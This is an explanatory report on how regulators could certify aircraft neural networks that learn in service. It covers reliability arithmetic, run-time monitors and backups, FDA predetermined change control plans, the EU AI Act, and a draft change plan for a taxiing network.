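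An impact analysis fails because nobody chooses what an aircraft learns from in service, so engineers would not know where to look for side effects. In the December example, they knew where to look because they had added the images of low sun. If a satellite receiver had an undetected error, the network would learn the wrong positions.

Configuration control depends partly on storage. The larger taxiing network has more than two million parameters, which take about 8 megabytes at four bytes each, so saving a copy after every flight takes little storage. Saving one ten times a second would take nearly 300 gigabytes an hour. If the learning rule is deterministic, the aircraft can instead save the starting weights and all the inputs, and investigators can recalculate the weights for any moment. They can then identify the version that was flying, although nobody approved it before it was used.

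An in-service report about one aircraft that keeps learning doesn't show whether the rest of the fleet has the same problem. If the Madrid aircraft leaves a taxiway because of something it learned, the other 199 may never learn the same thing, or they may learn it a week later. The manufacturer would have to test each network separately to find out, and the results would go out of date as the aircraft kept learning while they taxied. The FAA would therefore struggle to decide whether the condition is likely to develop in other aircraft.

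The obvious way around this is to approve the starting weights, the learning rule and a set of limits as the type design, so that changes within the limits are part of normal operation. Brake wear is already treated this way, since the design states how much wear is acceptable and mechanics can measure it. The approach could work for Neural-Fly, where a limit on a few coefficients also limits the force the controller can add. But nobody knows what limits on two million weights would keep an aircraft on the taxiway. The designer could limit the network's output instead, but a limit tight enough to prevent serious errors would leave little room for learning.

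A manufacturer could also reset the weights before every flight, as the Citation engineers did between trials. Each aircraft would then start in an approved condition, and nothing learned in one flight could cause trouble in a later one. The network would also lose whatever it had learned about the winter sun, so the manufacturer would handle that problem better by collecting recordings from all 200 aircraft and retraining one network on the ground. Resetting is much less of a drawback when the controller learns in order to handle damage, because it needs to adapt only until the aircraft lands.

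### Three billion flight hours

If engineers cannot test every version beforehand, it is tempting to rely on experience in service. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

$$P = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *λ*, the engineers need a failure-free period so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives

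$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For the airliner guideline of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, *λ* is 10⁻⁹ and *T* is about 3 × 10⁹ hours. One failure during that time raises *T* to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. The table assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Flying without a failure on one version | Hours | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
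|---|---|---|
| One aircraft for a year | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 200 aircraft for three months | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| 1,000 aircraft for a year | 3 million | 1 in a million hours |
| 1,000 aircraft for 1,000 years | 3 billion | 1 in a billion hours |

A manufacturer that releases a new version every three months must start collecting evidence again each time, unless it can justify carrying evidence over. If each aircraft learns separately, the first row of the table is the best case, and even that requires the network to stop changing for a year. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Simulating three billion hours at normal speed would take 10,000 computers 34 years, and the result would apply to real aircraft only as far as the simulator resembled them.

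An independent monitor and backup make the reliability requirement for a learned controller much easier to meet. In the X-62A example, an imperfect backup relaxed that requirement to one takeover in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating this rate takes 300,000 flight hours, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly in about five weeks and a single aircraft in 100 years. The fleet could gather some of this evidence before the new network takes control by running it in the background and recording its outputs, as NASA did with the learning network on the F-15 in 2003. This would reveal wrong estimates, but not how the aircraft would move if the network were steering. The calculation also assumes that the network and its protection fail independently. That assumption can easily be wrong, as it was for the taxiing monitors that took their context from the network.

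### Should regulators approve only frozen models?

The case for banning learning in service starts with the claim that an approval needs a fixed object. A frozen network is one function, which engineers can test and compare with the version on any aircraft. The best counterargument is that regulators could approve a learning rule with limits instead. That is fair when the rule adjusts only a handful of coefficients, although the limits depend on equations that can leave out something important, like the lag in the Rohrs example. For a large network that can revise all its weights, it seems right that approval needs a fixed object.

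Supporters of the ban also argue that evidence for one version is of little use in judging the next. That is true of evidence about the network, but a good part of a safety case can rest on safeguards outside it, as it did with the X-62A's safety trips. The FAA lists this kind of run-time assurance as a research topic and asks why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. Usually the backup is safe but not very useful. It can stop a taxiing aircraft, for example, but cannot bring it to the runway. An airline therefore still needs a network that rarely triggers the backup, and each new version needs its own evidence that it does so.

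The flight-hours arithmetic is a weaker argument than it looks, because manufacturers don't prove conventional software by flying it for three billion hours either. They rely on requirements, reviews and tests before release. A retrained frozen model goes through the same kind of process, but a model that changes in flight has no release at which engineers could apply it, so some of the checking would have to happen on board. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 2008 that part of certification could move to run time, with monitors checking the assumptions and claims in the safety case. The Navy system that keeps a reserve set of weights does something similar when it tests new weights against stored data. However, stored data cover only conditions somebody has already met, and an aircraft learns in service mainly to deal with new ones.

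The most serious objection to a ban is that some aircraft cannot wait for an update. Learning made the F-15 more stable when its canards moved the wrong way, but it helped cause an oscillation in some of the tests with a stuck stabilator. Whether a ban would lead to more deaths depends on how often learning would save an aircraft and how often it would endanger one.

Suppose damage that a frozen controller cannot handle occurs once in 100 million flight hours, and learning would save half of those aircraft, preventing five accidents per billion hours. If the controller learns on every flight, learning must cause fewer than five accidents per billion hours to be worthwhile. Showing this by flying would take 600 million hours without an accident.

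The calculation changes if the controller stays frozen until a monitor detects damage. Suppose a healthy aircraft starts learning only when the monitor raises a false alarm, once in 100,000 hours. Learning could then cause an accident in up to one of every 2,000 false alarms without doing more harm than good. About 6,000 trials without an accident would show that the rate is below this limit, and engineers could run most of them in simulation. This is a much more realistic target than 600 million flight hours, and the approach would need an exception to EASA's proposed ban only for the minutes after damage. However, safety would also depend heavily on the monitor, which would have to tell a stuck stabilator from a faulty pitch-rate sensor within seconds.

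## Approving future changes in advance in medical-device law

Under aviation rules, the manufacturer of a taxiing network must seek approval for each significant retraining, even one it foresaw when it first applied. US medical-device law lets a manufacturer get foreseen changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. The FAA wants proportionate ways to assure revised models, and a plan like this is an obvious candidate.

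### The three parts of a plan

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, much as an aviation authority does with a type design. The FDA proposed change plans for learned software in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

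Section 515C contains two safeguards. First, the device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot win approval for a poor device by promising to retrain it. Second, if a device reaches the market because it is substantially equivalent to an older one, it must be compared with the older device as the FDA authorised it, without any later changes made under the older device's plan.

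The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. The first part describes a limited number of specific changes and states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will get the same version. The second part, the modification protocol, covers data collection, retraining, tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

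One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. Suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points, so a retrained version's sensitivity must be at least 88%. If a retrained version detects 89.5% of 1,000 test emergencies, its true sensitivity could be as low as 87.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, so it fails. With the same score on 4,000 emergencies, the lower bound would be above 88.5%, and it would pass. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release that version under the plan.

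Good results don't expand what a plan allows. In the same example, a retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no test for predictions. In another example, the plan allows a manufacturer to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. This also requires a new application.

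### An update to lung-diagnosis software

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. The developers later retrained the model and tested it on a locked set of cases. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data, because two scans of the same person can look so alike that training on one would in effect give the model the answer for the other.

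The new version had to meet the same statistical limits as the original for both sensitivity and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears. Both are necessary because a model that diagnosed the disease in everyone would have perfect sensitivity. However, if the original had passed the limits comfortably, a worse version could still meet them. The protocol therefore also compared the two versions within subgroups of patients, and the new one could not be worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

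Other plans cover changes outside the model itself. ArteraAI Prostate estimates a prostate cancer patient's ten-year risks from microscope slides. Its plan lets the manufacturer qualify additional slide scanners, according to an FDA record copied by Innolitics.

### Few plans, and little learning in service

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of these plans, the public documents covered all the elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. For the rest, outsiders cannot fully check what the FDA agreed to.

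*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), more than half of them in radiology. If both counts used the same definitions, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 combined. The two studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently, but both found that most devices had no plan.

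These plans may become more common. In June, the FDA (2026) issued an order classifying a type of radiology software defined partly by having such a plan. The FDA has also drafted guidance on plans for medical devices in general, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finishing that guidance among the agency's priorities for 2026.

The guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically in service, which the FDA calls "continuous learning", and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. In practice, according to *AEGIS*, devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and even a change within an authorised plan needs controlled validation. Eglovitch's figures do not show whether any of the 43 plans allows automatic changes.

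The FDA's recommendations make it hard to write a predetermined plan for a device that changes with every patient. They call for testing each change on data the model has never seen and comparing the result with both the original and the latest version. The device would have to run these tests itself. A hospital could let it do so overnight and keep the old version running until morning. A damaged aircraft cannot wait that long, so predetermined plans suit in-service updates much better than learning in flight.

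### What the EU AI Act changes for aircraft

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. "Retraining on new images" might be enough, or the provider might have to name the images, the tests and the limits.

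Article 43(4) applies to systems that keep learning after they reach the market. For the same systems, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a taxiing network might hold an aircraft one metre right of the centreline while estimating that the aircraft is on it. If the network then learns from its own estimates, each new image reinforces the one-metre error. An independent satellite position would break the loop.

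Articles 15 and 43(4) of the Act do not apply directly to aircraft. The Act lists the EU's main aviation safety law only as far as it concerns drones and their equipment, and even to those it applies only a few of its articles. Article 108 instead requires the authorities to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15 but not Article 43(4). Article 15's rule on feedback loops can therefore enter aviation rules through EASA's work, but an exemption for planned changes would have to come from aviation law itself. EASA has instead proposed banning adaptive learning in safety-related systems, though the ban would not prevent it from accepting plans for frozen models that engineers retrain on the ground.

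*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the European reform would introduce predetermined plans for changes. It objects that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and that manufacturers of innovative systems often cannot anticipate them.

### A draft plan for a runway-tracking network

The case of the 200 aircraft whose taxiing network performed poorly in the low December sun shows what a plan for aviation might contain. The limits below are examples.

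| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights, after retraining on more images from the approved runways and hours, and new limits for the monitor of internal values, calculated by the approved method |
| Changes that need a new approval | Longer hours, other runways, a new camera or network structure, and any change to the steering rule, satellite cross-check or backup |
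| Locked test set | Three sets of 4,100 simulated trips, one for each permitted attempt, plus recordings from real aircraft; the training team sees none of them |
| Acceptance limits | No failed trips in the set, separate limits for low sun and other difficult conditions, and an average position error at most 5 centimetres above the original network's |
| Release | Four stages, starting with ten aircraft on which the old network still steers |
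| Rollback | Return to the old network, its monitor limits and its noon cut-off if the backup takes over twice for the same reason |

The permitted change is narrow, but it would have covered the December problem if the manufacturer had included retraining for different light. It would not cover a new style of runway marking. A broader entry, such as "any retraining that improves performance", would cover both, but the authority would be approving tests for problems nobody had described.

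Engineers have to divide the recordings by whole trips, as Fibresolve's developers divided their data by patient. If they divided the images at random, the test set would contain near-copies of the training images.

The number 4,100 comes from allowing three attempts. A network that fails on one trip in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a failure. With three such networks, the chance that at least one passes rises to 14%. Requiring 4,100 trips per attempt lowers that chance to just under 5%, and each attempt then takes 205 hours of simulation.

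A system that completes all 4,100 trips may still have a weakness in one condition, such as low sun. If only 5% of the trips have low sun, there are 205 of them, and completing them all rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 68 in that light. The separate limit for low sun therefore needs 4,100 low-sun trips to be as strict as the overall one.

Comparing each update with the original network, rather than with the previous version, prevents gradual decline. If the original's average position error were 50 centimetres and the plan allowed each version to be 5 centimetres worse than the one before, ten updates could double the error while passing every test.

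Staged release is meant to find faults that the tests missed. The next table assumes that each aircraft makes five trips a day and each stage lasts 30 days. The last column gives the fault rate at which each stage would have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

| Stage | Trips | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aircraft, old network steering | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 aircraft, new network steering | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
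| 50 aircraft | 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| All 200 aircraft | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the new network failed once in 500 trips and the manufacturer released it to the whole fleet immediately, there would be two failures a day, or about six if the manufacturer took three days to react. With ten aircraft, there would be an average of 0.3 failures in the same three days. But a network released in April would pass through all four stages by August without operating under a low winter sun, so the plan should have the manufacturer compare the network's estimates with satellite positions again in December.

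A rollback has to restore the noon cut-off and the old monitor limits along with the old weights. The old network had the December problem, so it is safe only with the cut-off, and its monitor needs the limits that engineers calculated for that network. Aircraft should switch networks while parked, because switching during taxiing could make the position estimate jump.

### From hospitals to aircraft

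The first difference is how much harm a mistake can do before a person intervenes. Most of the FDA's examples leave the final decision to a clinician, who may catch a wrong recommendation. On an aircraft, the monitor and backup have to guard against the network's mistakes, so the draft plan keeps the backup fixed while the network changes. Without a backup, 4,100 successful trips would be far too little evidence for any function whose failure could destroy an airliner. The severity of a possible failure determines how much a plan can safely leave to the manufacturer, but it doesn't rule out a plan in medicine, where the FDA will discuss plans even for life-sustaining devices.

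Shared faults are harder to contain in aviation than in medicine. An update sent to every device can spread an error, but a hospital can usually send scans to a radiologist if its software fails. If low sun causes every taxiing network at an airport to fail on the same morning, several aircraft may stop on the runways and taxiways at once. A failure rate per trip does not measure this risk, so the plan also needs a limit on failures with the same cause at one airport. The FDA allows software versions to differ between hospitals, as in its ventilator example, where retraining adapts the software to individual sites. That would not suit aircraft, because they move between airports.

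Aviation has an advantage over medicine in finding errors. It could take ten years to learn that one of ArteraAI Prostate's predictions was wrong. *AEGIS* also points out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses gradual decline, because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. A taxiing aircraft can compare its estimates with a satellite position on every trip, which would give the manufacturer of the 200 networks 1,000 checked trips a day. Small errors would show up in these records long before an aircraft left the runway. An inner-loop controller is harder to check because there is no equally simple right answer for each command. Its first obvious error could come seconds before an accident, too late for a rollback on the ground to help.
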